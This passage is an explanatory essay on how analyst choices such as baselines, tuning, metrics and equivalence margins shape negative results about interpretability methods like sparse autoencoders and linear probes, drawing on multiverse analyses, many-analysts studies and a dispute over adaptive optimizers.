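# How Robust Negative Results about Interpretability Methods Are to Analyst Choices

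## What a negative result claims, and the choices behind it

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. For language models, most interpretability methods work on activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes from the text and passes on. Researchers hope that these methods will catch deception that a model's answers would hide, or let them correct a behaviour at its source. Many studies have concluded that a particular method does not work, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects documented failures across most of the main families of methods. Each of these conclusions depends on an experiment in which researchers chose the model, the comparison and the scoring. Other competent researchers could have chosen differently, and only some of the conclusions would still hold if they had.

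A linear probe, about the simplest method in use, is a linear classifier trained to tell activations from inputs that have some property apart from activations from inputs that lack it. If it succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept a person could name. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs to push its output towards a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of components and connections that jointly contribute to a behaviour. Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.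 The dispute is over whether this text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, including prompts that carry a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get round a model's safety training. They compared an ordinary linear probe with probes that could use only one or a few SAE features. The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The team had expected them to do better, reasoning that a classifier built from a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

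### What "does not work" can mean

The SAE probes performed worse than a baseline, the simpler or rival method against which researchers judge a new one. This comparative result does not show that SAE features lack information about harmful intent. They evidently carry some, since probes on about twenty of them did well on prompts similar to the training set.

A method can also fail, without being compared to a rival, on a test that any correct explanation would have to pass. If a map of the "important" pixels in an image looks the same after researchers scramble the network's weights, it is hard to see how the map explains what the network learned. Researchers still have to judge whether passing the test is really necessary and how widely one failure applies. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that the outcome of such a check depends on how method,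 model and task interact, so a failure on one combination does not show that the method ignores the weights in general.

A negative result can also mean that the effect is real but too small to matter. For example, steering could measurably shift a model's answers in the right direction and still be useless. This claim has no content until someone specifies how small is too small, which studies often fail to do.

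Evidence against one of these claims may not be evidence against the others. Showing that an SAE feature beats chance does not refute a finding that it loses to a linear probe. A method that loses to every baseline on detection might still accurately describe part of the model.

### From a failed test to a failed method

The claim that a method fails is broader than the observation that one implementation failed on one task. It also covers other tasks, models and settings, and versions of the method that nobody has built yet.

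Smith and colleagues did not regard any single negative result as a strong reason to change one's mind, because nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs, and they found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. Their data fit at least two explanations. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE worked as it should and the linear probe succeeded by mixing many concepts. Or the model may have the concept and the SAE missed it. A better SAE would probably not help in the first case but would in the second, yet the scores are the same in both cases. The team was pessimistic more broadly because parallel projects had reported negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, and convincing wins over baselines were scarce.

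Barez and colleagues warn that positive results may not generalize either, since an intervention that steers one model on one task may not transfer to another model or setting. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) raises the same concern about the simplified tasks and small models that much of the field relies on. If successes in such settings are weak evidence about realistic settings, then failures in them are weak evidence too.

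Some methods fail because they are used to answer questions they were not designed for. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide a prediction among the parts of the input, explains failures this way throughout, for example when someone uses a method to answer a causal question. This explanation can be fair, but it can also excuse any failure unless the method's supporters said beforehand which questions the method does answer.

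Laboratory science has the same problem. According to *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, a single failure to replicate does not settle whether a finding is true. The original result may have been a false positive, but the repeat may equally have been a false negative because it used too few samples or was poorly executed. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) says a negative result is informative when it comes with a clearly stated hypothesis, controlled conditions, and some account of where and why the method failed.

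### Flexibility works in both directions

Scientists mostly worry about analytic freedom because it produces false positives. An author who tries enough analyses will find one with a significant effect, a practice known as p-hacking. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) described the opposite practice, "null hacking", in which people who repeat a study pursue a null result. The design of a replication can favor a null result before any analysis starts. In one case the paper cites, a study of charitable appeals had sent letters, and 11.8% of recipients gave money. The failed replication sent a mass email, and fewer than 0.002% of recipients donated. With so little engagement, the wording of the appeal could not make a difference. Preregistration, which means publicly fixing the analysis in advance, does not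 prevent null hacking, because a researcher can preregister choices that look strict and reliably make a significant result less likely.

In interpretability, a critic might run the SAE at its default settings while tuning the probe, or pick a concept that was rare in the SAE's training data. A defender might change the layer, retrain on more data, drop the concepts that went badly, and report the version that finally wins. Either could do this without being dishonest. Smith and colleagues partly protected their negative result against this problem. When their first results were disappointing, they retrained and fine-tuned their SAEs on chat data in case the originals had been at an unfair disadvantage. This improved the SAEs' scores, but not enough to beat the probes.

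Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) formalized this problem in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher fixes before training, and comparing two algorithms J and K means searching over some range of them for each. One range can yield "J outperforms K" and another the opposite. Cooper and colleagues call a procedure deceptive if it could produce a conclusion and could also, with a different configuration or different random numbers, produce its negation. A significance test doesn't protect against this, because it accounts for the noise within one search but not for the choice of what to search. To find a procedure that does, they imagine a demon who picks the settings in order to mislead. If the demon cannot overturn a conclusion within a stated limit on computing time, an honest researcher cannot overturn it by accident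 within that limit either. This guarantees only that the procedure won't produce contradictory conclusions, not that it correctly identifies the better algorithm.

### The points of choice

An analyst choice is a decision that the research question does not determine. It is defensible if a competent researcher could justify it for the same question. A specification is one complete set of choices, and each specification yields one result. Social scientists measure how much results vary across specifications, mainly with multiverse analyses and many-analysts studies. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run many specifications, and in a many-analysts study, independent teams analyze the same data.

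Before counting disagreements between specifications, an analyst needs to know whether they estimate the same quantity. The exact quantity an analysis sets out to estimate is called the estimand, and *What Is Your Estimand?* asks researchers to state it in precise terms that exist outside any statistical model. An example is "the mean difference in detection score between a twenty-feature SAE probe and a linear probe, in this model, over jailbreaks absent from training," whereas "whether SAEs work" is too vague to be an estimand.

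In a study that compares SAE probes with linear probes, the choices fall at these points:

| Point of choice | Options that someone could defend | What a change usually affects |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Small or large; before or after chat training | The estimand |
| Task | Harmful intent, topic of the query, a simple text pattern | The estimand |
| Data | Test prompts like the training ones, or new jailbreaks | The estimand |
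| Method variant | SAE trained on general text or on chats; one feature or twenty; which layer | The estimand, unless the claim is about the best available variant |
| Baseline | Linear probe, untrained SAE, simply asking the model | The estimand |
| Tuning budget | Defaults, equal effort for both sides, tuning until gains stop | Either: "as shipped" and "at its best" are different quantities |
| Metric | Accuracy, ranking quality, error on the worst jailbreak | The estimand |
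| Scorer | Human labels, another model's labels, keyword matching | The estimand if the scorers have different things in view, otherwise the error |
| Exclusions | Keep or drop ambiguous prompts | Either |
| Statistical test | Test over training runs, or resampling of prompts | Mostly the estimate and its error |

Most rows change the question, which makes it hard to justify running every combination and counting the results as votes. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, give three ways alternatives can fail to be interchangeable. One option may measure the intended thing better than another, target a different effect, or give a more precise estimate. If two options are alike in all these respects, the choice between them is arbitrary, and a conclusion that changes with it is fragile. If they target different effects, a changed conclusion means only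 that the two questions have different answers. If one option is plainly the worse measure, its conflicting result deserves little weight. They also allow for cases where nobody can tell which of these applies. Much of interpretability probably belongs there, since, as Smith and colleagues note for SAEs, there is no list of the model's true features to check against.

A single set of runs can serve several estimands. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) lists some for systems that carry out tasks: success on the tasks as given, success reweighted to a stated population of tasks, success according to a weak automatic checker, and success set against cost. A ranking on one of these may not hold for the others. The choice of statistical test can also change the estimand, which is easy to miss. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design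 for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the difference between two methods on one particular test set from the difference over the population that the test items came from. If one method happens to suit that test set, more training runs will not reveal it.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Many negative results rest on a non-significant comparison. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. A p-value above 0.05 means they would not be very surprising. This can happen because the methods perform alike, or because the study had too little statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and in almost all of them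 the claim rested on non-significance alone.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst fixes a margin D in advance, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the true effect is at or below −D, and that it is at or above +D. If both fall at the 5% level, the effect lies inside the margin. With an observed mean difference d and a standard error SE (the typical error of that mean), the two one-sided tests use

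$$t_L = \frac{d + D}{SE}, \qquad t_U = \frac{d - D}{SE}$$

Here t_L must be large enough to reject "at or below −D", and t_U negative enough to reject "at or above +D". Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly between −D and +D gives the same decision. The interval is 90% because each test is one-sided with a 5% significance level.

In this example with invented numbers, a team trains an SAE probe and a linear probe five times, each on a fresh sample of prompts, and records the difference in AUROC (SAE minus linear). AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The mean difference is −0.006, with a standard error of 0.010. The team had decided beforehand that a difference smaller than 0.02 would not affect which detector it used.

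The ordinary test gives t = −0.6, which is far from significant, but this does not establish that the probes perform equally well. t_L is (−0.006 + 0.02)/0.010 = 1.4, below the 2.13 required with five pairs, so the team cannot rule out that the SAE probe is worse by 0.02 or more. t_U is −2.6, which does pass, so the team can claim that the SAE probe brings no gain as large as 0.02, though it cannot claim equivalence. That one-sided result is enough for a critic who argues that a method adds nothing worthwhile over the baseline.

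Now keep the mean and the run-to-run spread fixed, and add runs:

| Pairs of runs | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.02? | Smallest margin the data support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | −0.027 to 0.015 | No | No | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.005 | −0.015 to 0.003 | No | Yes | 0.015 |
| 80 | 0.0025 | −0.010 to −0.002 | Yes | Yes | 0.010 |

With eighty pairs, the SAE probe is significantly worse than the baseline and also practically equivalent to it, so "Loses to a linear probe" and "Matches a linear probe" would both be accurate headlines. If the team had set D at 0.01, even eighty pairs would not quite have shown equivalence, because the unrounded interval extends slightly below −0.01.

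The margin is therefore an analyst choice too, and an influential one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest basing it on what is at stake, for instance the smallest difference that would still support the theory or change what practitioners do. They accept that researchers will choose differently and ask them to justify their choices openly. Interpretability has some examples to follow. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares a more flexible neural-network probe with a linear one across ten models, sets the margin at 0.03, twice a tolerance taken from its own measurements of how much layers differ. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of picking one, as in the last column above. With more than eleven thousand paired trials, even an effect far too small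 to matter would have been statistically significant. Readers still have to judge whether the reported margin is small enough for their purpose.

An equivalence test needs more observations when its margin is narrower. Lakens's approximation shows that comparing two groups with 80% power takes 108 observations per group for a margin of 0.4 standard deviations, 429 for 0.2 and 1,713 for 0.1, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the required sample. Machine-learning studies often stop at two or three training runs. Knopov and Shvai re-examined one such comparison, in which two training methods with two runs each had scored within 0.006 AUROC of each other, but a test with a margin of 0.01 had failed to show equivalence. Given the variance in those runs, the test had about a 3% chance of succeeding. Even if the two methods were exactly equal, 80% power would have required twelve runs per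 method.

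## How social scientists measure the effect of analyst choices

Extra training runs reduce random error, but every run uses the same metric, baseline and exclusion rule. Multiverse analyses and many-analysts studies measure how much a conclusion depends on such choices. Social scientists developed both designs mainly to expose fragile positive findings, so both need some adjustment before they can be applied to negative results.

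### Running every defensible analysis

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a multiverse. Researchers list the decisions that someone could have made differently, find legitimate alternatives for each, combine them, and throw out the combinations that make no sense. Then they run the analysis for each remaining combination and report all the results.

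The method's inventors demonstrated it in 2016 on a published survey of 275 women. The original researchers had reported that during the fertile days of the menstrual cycle, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). Their hypothesis left at least five decisions open: which days count as fertile, how to predict the next period, who counts as single, whether to drop women with irregular cycles, and whether to drop women who were unsure of their dates. Where they could, the inventors took alternatives from the original team's other papers, which made the alternatives hard to dismiss as unreasonable.

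The five decisions had 5, 2, 3, 3 and 2 options, which makes 180 combinations. Sixty of these were inconsistent because they used one estimate of a woman's cycle length to predict her next period and another to decide whether to exclude her. Seven of the remaining 120 gave a significant result.

In a second survey, of 502 women, 49% of 210 specifications supported an effect on social attitudes. Most of the split came from how the reanalysts classified women who chose the answer "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was nearly always significant when they counted these women as single and never significant when they counted them as being in a relationship. More computation cannot settle which classification is right, but a clearer question in the next survey would remove the choice.

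The number of specifications is the number of options for each decision, multiplied together, so it grows fast. Ten yes-or-no decisions give 1,024 specifications, and twenty give more than a million. That many is manageable with survey data, but not if each one requires training a new SAE. Researchers can instead run a random sample of the specifications. Linde and colleagues prefer a "mini-multiverse" of the few decisions that probably matter most. They want researchers to preregister it, since picking those decisions is itself an analyst choice.

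Most of the judgment is in deciding which analyses are defensible. *Multicurious*, a guide to the method (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), suggests asking whether an analysis could survive peer review if it were the only one in the paper. It applies this test to whole specifications because two reasonable options can be unreasonable together. For example, a strict rule for removing outliers may be fine in general, but not when the sample is small and the analyst then fits a complicated model to it.

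### The specification curve and its joint test

To draw a specification curve, the analyst sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and marks under each one the choices that produced it. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) applies this method to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously. Critics had already published four letters proposing analyses in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications, varying which extreme storms to drop, how to score a name's femininity, which regression model to fit, what to control for, and what form the effect should take. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more for a feminine name, and only 37 of them were statistically significant.

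The count of 37 significant specifications out of 1,728 is hard to interpret on its own. All the specifications use the same storms, so their results tend to be correlated, and ordinary formulas for independent tests do not apply. The joint test uses simulation instead. The analyst shuffles the names among the storms, which breaks any real link between names and deaths, and runs all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data. Repeating this 500 times shows what the curve looks like when names have no effect. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, so the p-value is 425/500 = 0.85.

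Simonsohn and colleagues also tested two claims from an experiment in which researchers had sent employers fictitious résumés under different names. The p-values in this table come from the joint test:

| Claim | Median effect | Specifications with the predicted sign | Of these, individually significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 (p = 0.850) |
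| Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 (p < 0.002) |
| They also gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 (p = 0.162) |

The middle column shows, surprisingly, that agreement in sign is weak evidence by itself. Nearly 99% of the hurricane specifications had the predicted sign, but datasets with shuffled names often had about as large a share. All 90 résumé specifications agreed in sign, but so did all the specifications in a quarter of the shuffled résumé datasets, in one direction or the other (the p-value is half of that because the test counts exact ties as half). The callback finding is convincing because the effects were also large enough to be significant in almost every specification.

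The joint test protects against specifications whose statistical assumptions are violated, but not against those that measure the wrong thing. In the supplement to the published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), Simonsohn and colleagues simulated data that contained no effect and violated the assumptions of the regression they ran. Individual regressions produced false positives more than 40% of the time, while the joint test's rate stayed at or just above the intended 5%. The test also assumes that any storm could have received any name, which is doubtful here because all storms before 1979 had names of one gender. On R-universe, the developers of specr, a software package for drawing these curves, explain that they hesitated to add the joint test because they were unsure when it is appropriate.

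### Giving the same data to independent analysts

A multiverse contains only the analyses that its builders thought of. Many-analysts studies show which analyses other researchers would choose. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) ran a similar project on brain-imaging data, and Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same data on immigration and public support for social policy. The teams' results varied in all three studies, which Short and colleagues attribute to defensible decisions rather than errors.

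The organizers may have picked topics on which researchers were likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) used a stratified random sample of 100 published studies to get a fairer picture. For each study, at least five analysts received the same claim, along with the original data and article. Altogether, 457 people produced 504 reanalyses, each reporting a single main result.

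Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. All the analysts backed the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half of them did in 80. If each analyst had independently reached the original conclusion with probability 0.74, all five would have done so in about 22% of studies (0.74⁵). The observed share was 34%, so the disagreement was somewhat concentrated in particular studies. *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, a partner institution, described the analysts' conclusions as "completely different" from the original ones, which is false for the 74% of reanalyses that reached the original conclusion.

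The effect sizes agreed less well than the conclusions did. Aczel and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Only 34% of the new estimates fell within 0.05 of the original, and 57% fell within 0.20. A claim about an effect's direction can therefore be much more robust than a claim about its size from the same data. This matters for negative results such as "the effect is too small to care about", which are claims about size.

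The data give little evidence that weak analysts explain the disagreement. Analysts who rated their statistical expertise higher were no more likely to agree with the original study, though most rated themselves highly, so a trend would be hard to see. Other researchers checked a subset of the analyses, and the ones they judged to be of high quality were, if anything, less unanimous than the ones of medium quality. The type of study mattered more. Nearly half of the claims from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational data. Aczel and colleagues suggest that experiments leave fewer decisions open because experimenters control how the data are generated and measure fewer variables.

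### Different answers or different questions

Auspurg and Brüderl, two sociologists who reanalyzed the red-card data, argue that the teams had answered different questions. A team could ask whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards, or whether a referee would have treated the same player differently if the player had had lighter skin. Only the second question calls for adjusting for factors like playing position. If two teams disagree because they answered different questions, both may be right, and the spread between their results measures how vague the assignment was.

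Aczel and colleagues partly guarded against this by using only claims that matched a single test result in the original article. But they deliberately worded each claim in conceptual terms, so the analysts still had to decide what to measure. They accept that vague claims probably explain some of the variation, but say they could not test how much. They also point to a project in which 46 teams analyzed the same speech recordings. Whether a team found support for a theoretical prediction depended on which property of the speech signal it measured. It is not obvious whether those teams disagreed about the method or about the question.

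With the three criteria of Del Giudice and Gangestad (measurement, effect and precision), an analyst can sort such cases before running anything. The answer determines what to do with the options:

- If the options are equivalent on all three counts (Type E), they belong in one multiverse. Two reasonable cutoffs for removing outliers would usually qualify.
- If one is known to be worse, or targets another effect (Type N), the analyst leaves it out or reports it in a separate analysis. A probe trained on labels known to be wrong is no alternative to one trained on corrected labels.
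- If nobody knows which option is better (Type U), the analyst runs a separate multiverse for each and treats the exercise as exploratory. Choosing which layer of a model to probe is often like this.

A researcher could abuse the scheme by labelling every inconvenient option as Type N. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers have to publish their reasons for each label, so that others can challenge them. That seems right, but researchers can then dispute the labels instead. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, makes this point in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a post about a paper she wrote with Julia Rohrer and Andrew Gelman. There is no reason to expect researchers to agree on a multiverse more easily than on a single analysis.

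Short and colleagues would keep non-equivalent options when the aim is to understand why published findings differ, since researchers used all of those options. When the aim is to estimate one effect, they suggest limiting the multiverse to equivalent options. Their example is a signal-detection task, which researchers score either by the share of correct answers or by d′, a measure that corrects for a tendency to answer "yes". Both scores are common and defensible, but they aren't equivalent because they measure different things.

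### What inferior specifications do to a multiverse

Del Giudice and Gangestad used a simulation with a known true effect to show how much careless sorting can distort results. They generated data on 300 imaginary people in whom inflammation raises depression with a standardized effect of 0.20. The simulated analyst cannot observe inflammation directly and instead has four blood markers, one of which measures it poorly.

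They first combined all 19 ways to use the markers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers, as an unreflective analyst might, which gave 1,216 specifications. The estimates ran from −0.16 to 0.25 with a median of 0.01, and 27% were significant. Anyone who saw only this distribution would conclude that inflammation has no reliable effect on depression.

Much of the error came from controlling for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression cause in the simulation. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation tend to be more depressed, because their fatigue is more likely to come from depression. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a negative association that offsets the true positive effect. Half of the 16 sets of controls included fatigue. Many specifications also relied on a single marker, which measures inflammation poorly.

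Del Giudice and Gangestad then combined the markers, controlled only for variables that the causal model called for, and varied only the choices they judged to be arbitrary. The six resulting specifications gave estimates between 0.14 and 0.16, all significant. These fall short of 0.20 because even the combined markers are imperfect. But the analyst in this example would not know for certain that fatigue is a consequence of depression. If it were instead a step on the way from inflammation to depression, controlling for it could be correct, and six specifications built on that assumption gave estimates from −0.04 to 0.01. The data fit both causal models equally well. An honest analyst would report both small multiverses and explain that the conclusion depends on the causal role of fatigue, which is far more useful than reporting a median of 0.01.

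This problem is hard to avoid. If five yes-or-no decisions each have one better option, only one specification in 32 makes the better choice every time. With three options per decision, it is one in 243. If the extra specifications in a larger multiverse are poor, it contains proportionally less information, even though it looks more thorough.

Political scientists have since had this argument about real data. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) recount in *IPMAN* how Ganslmeier and Vlandas built a multiverse of 3.6 billion specifications, counted how many estimates were significant and in which direction, and concluded that findings in political science lack robustness. Auspurg replied that many of these specifications were poorly justified, some because they violated the assumptions of the regression, and that removing most of the unjustified specifications made the estimates more stable. In their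 rejoinder, Ganslmeier and Vlandas stressed that their method lets researchers see which assumptions matter most, a more modest claim than their original conclusion and easier to defend.

The size of the multiverse did not matter in this exchange. Even a billion specifications can be informative if the analyst examines which choices change the result, and Linde, Sun and Chan propose a way of plotting a multiverse that shows only the most influential decisions. The problem is counting results without examining which choices produced them. Linde and colleagues cite a review in which about a quarter of published multiverse analyses tended towards this kind of counting.

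### Why a share of specifications is not a probability

Hullman warns that when 80% of specifications support a claim, the claim does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being true. Linde, Sun and Chan use the phrase "illusion of probability" for the impression that a smooth plot of estimates gives.

The share of specifications in which a method wins depends on how finely the analyst divides the options. Suppose an SAE probe beats a linear probe at its default settings and loses to it after tuning. An analyst who lists two options, "default" and "tuned", finds that the SAE probe wins in half of the specifications. Another analyst with the same probes divides "tuned" into light, moderate and heavy tuning, and finds that it wins in a quarter. If both analysts cross this decision with ten others that don't affect which probe wins, the shares remain a half and a quarter, even though each is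 now based on thousands of specifications.

A separate problem is that specifications overlap. A thousand analyses of the same hurricanes provide far less evidence than a thousand independent analyses would. If the sample happens to include a few deadly storms with feminine names, that coincidence will skew the results of most specifications.

The share of specifications that support a finding is the chance that a researcher who picked one at random from the list would report that finding. Measures such as the flip rate, the probability that two randomly drawn specifications disagree, describe the list in the same way. They can help readers judge how far to trust a single published analysis, provided that the list roughly reflects how real researchers choose. Inferring that the claim is true also requires reasons to think that the common specifications are the better ones.

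### When the finding under test is a null

Poor specifications do not scatter their results evenly around the truth. Noisy measurement, in particular, pulls associations towards zero. If a measure has reliability ρ (the proportion of its variance that is signal, assuming that all of the signal concerns the right thing), then a true correlation shows up as

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

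when the other variable is measured perfectly. Del Giudice and Gangestad criticize a large multiverse on teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology on these grounds. One of its measures was a 25-item questionnaire with a reliability of about 0.80. The multiverse also included scores based on only a few of those items, and a single item has an expected reliability of about 0.14. With the full questionnaire, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.18. With one item it would appear as about 0.07, and detecting it would take nearly six times as many people. More than 15,000 of the measures in that multiverse were shortened ones of this sort.

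Adding such specifications only weakens a positive finding, but it can artificially produce a negative one. Someone defending a positive claim therefore has every reason to leave them out, while someone who wants to show that there is no effect can add them and cite the size of the multiverse to appear more rigorous.

Many negative results in interpretability are comparisons between methods, so the effect of a poor specification depends on which method it hurts. If it hurts both equally, for instance because the labels are noisy, the gap between them shrinks. If it hurts only the new method, say because the SAEs had too little training, the new method loses more often. If it hurts only the baseline, the new method wins more often. Someone checking a claim that SAEs lose to linear probes should therefore assess the quality of each method's options separately, because trying the same number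 of options for each doesn't make the comparison fair if one method's options are worse.

Authors usually leave out the combinations of choices for which the computation breaks down. Linde and colleagues, in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend reporting them. In machine learning, an analyst can count a training run that diverges as a failure of the method or treat it as missing data. This choice can determine the conclusion about a method that often fails to train but works well when training succeeds.

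The usual summaries of a multiverse also need replacing when the claim is negative. Analysts commonly report the percentage of specifications with a significant effect. A high percentage gives some support to a positive claim, but a low percentage may only mean that every specification had too little data. The joint test has the same limitation. Its p-value of 0.85 for the hurricanes means that the data are consistent with names having no effect, but they might be about as consistent with a small effect. To support a null, the analyst has to run an equivalence test in each specification.

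A multiverse analysis can still strengthen a null result. Hullman gives the example of Rohrer and colleagues, who used one to show how consistently birth order fails to predict personality traits. Such evidence is most persuasive when the multiverse includes the specifications that believers in the effect would have chosen, because they cannot then say that the right analysis would have found it.

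Null hacking, also known as reverse p-hacking, is the deliberate or half-conscious version of the padding problem. Bryan and colleagues, who produced software for specification curves as part of their work on null hacking, believe it should change how readers interpret many published failed replications. Economists can look for signs of it in checks that authors hope to pass, such as a test that two groups were alike before the experiment began. If the groups were alike and nobody suppressed any results, the p-values from many such checks would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A shortage of low values suggests that authors reworked or dropped the checks that failed, or that journals rejected those papers.

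In the study by Aczel and colleagues, the mean effect fell from 0.73 in the original articles to 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the median fell from 0.43 to 0.35. They note that the original authors may have favored analyses with large effects, that the reanalysts may have favored analyses with small ones, or both. Scientists get credit for saying something new, which can give reanalysts an incentive to disagree with the published result.

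All 100 claims in that sample were positive, because the organizers selected claims that rested on a significant result. The 24% of reanalyses that found no effect, or no clear one, is therefore a rate for published effects only. It does not estimate how often reanalysis would turn a published null into an effect. A null that rests on a badly tuned method or a noisy measure could be very easy to overturn, though nulls may be overturned less often overall because the reanalysis has to reach a significance threshold.

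## Three disputed negative results in machine learning: optimizers, reasoning puzzles and debate

One well-documented negative result about optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's parameters during training, changed with better tuning. Of two later disputes, one was about which puzzles and answer formats to score, and the other was about what to compare a debate with. None of the three is about interpretability, but in each one other researchers changed the disputed choices and ran new experiments.

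### Adaptive optimizers and the settings left at their defaults

At each training step, an optimizer takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient g, which gives the change in the model's error for a small change in each parameter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every parameter against its gradient, scaled by a learning rate η. Momentum uses a running sum u of past gradients instead of the latest one. Adam, the most popular of the "adaptive" methods, also divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient:

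$$\text{Momentum:}\quad u_{t+1} = \gamma u_t + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, u_{t+1}$$

$$\text{Adam:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{s_{t+1}}+\epsilon}$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, α is Adam's learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient with decay rate β₁, and s is a running average of the squared gradient. Adam's designers added the small constant ε only to prevent division by zero.

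Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, compared SGD and momentum with three adaptive methods: Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp. They trained an image classifier, a language model on *War and Peace*, and two sentence parsers to see which optimizer generalized best to data outside the training set. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, SGD misclassified 7.65% of the test images, compared with 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. Some other gaps were tiny; one parser scored 91.24 with SGD and 91.11 with Adam.

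They also constructed a dataset on which adaptive methods fail. The first feature of each example equals its label y, which is +1 or −1. The next two features always equal 1, and each remaining feature is nonzero in only one example, so it doesn't help classify any other. SGD classifies new examples perfectly. The adaptive methods give the first three features the same positive weight τ, so a new example scores τ(y + 2). This score is positive for both labels, so these methods classify every new example as positive. Wilson and colleagues concluded from all their results that adaptive methods "are not advantageous for machine learning".

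The tuning looked fair. For every optimizer, they searched over the learning rate and how it shrinks during training, and they extended the range whenever the best value lay at its edge. They left the other settings at their defaults because searching over every setting was infeasible and the first two had mattered most.

In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the code that Wilson and colleagues had released. They reproduced the original result with the original hyperparameter search, but when they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers in the rerun reached nearly the same test error. In their own training setup, they closed the gap without tuning ε by searching a wider range of learning-rate schedules.

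### The inclusion argument

Choi and colleagues had a reason to expect this. Suppose that one parameter's gradient is usually about 0.01 and another's about 0.0001. With ε at its usual default of 10⁻⁸, Adam divides each gradient by roughly its own size, so both parameters move by about α. With ε = 1, both denominators are close to 1, and the first parameter moves about a hundred times as far as the second, just as it would under SGD. The adaptive part of Adam fades away as ε grows. If β₁ = γ, then m = (1 − β₁)u, and choosing α = ηε/(1 − β₁) gives

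$$\alpha\,\frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{s_{t+1}}+\epsilon} \;=\; \eta\,u_{t+1}\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{s_{t+1}}+\epsilon}\;\longrightarrow\;\eta\,u_{t+1}\quad\text{as }\epsilon\to\infty$$

which is the momentum update. (Adam also applies a correction in its first steps, which a suitable learning-rate schedule can undo.) Momentum in turn becomes SGD when γ = 0. So Adam can imitate any run of momentum or SGD as closely as one likes, and the best result in a larger set can't be worse than the best result in a smaller set inside it. If Adam loses to momentum, nobody has tuned Adam enough.

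The argument holds for any metric if the analyst tunes fully for that metric. Someone who runs only fifty trials may not find the right ε, so Choi and colleagues also tested the argument, using 10, 50 or 100 trials depending on the task. The more general optimizer never did worse than its special cases by more than the error bars. The best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, and one, for the Adam variant NAdam, was 9,475. The argument doesn't apply when comparing Adam with RMSProp, because neither is a special case of the other. In the tests, neither consistently did better.

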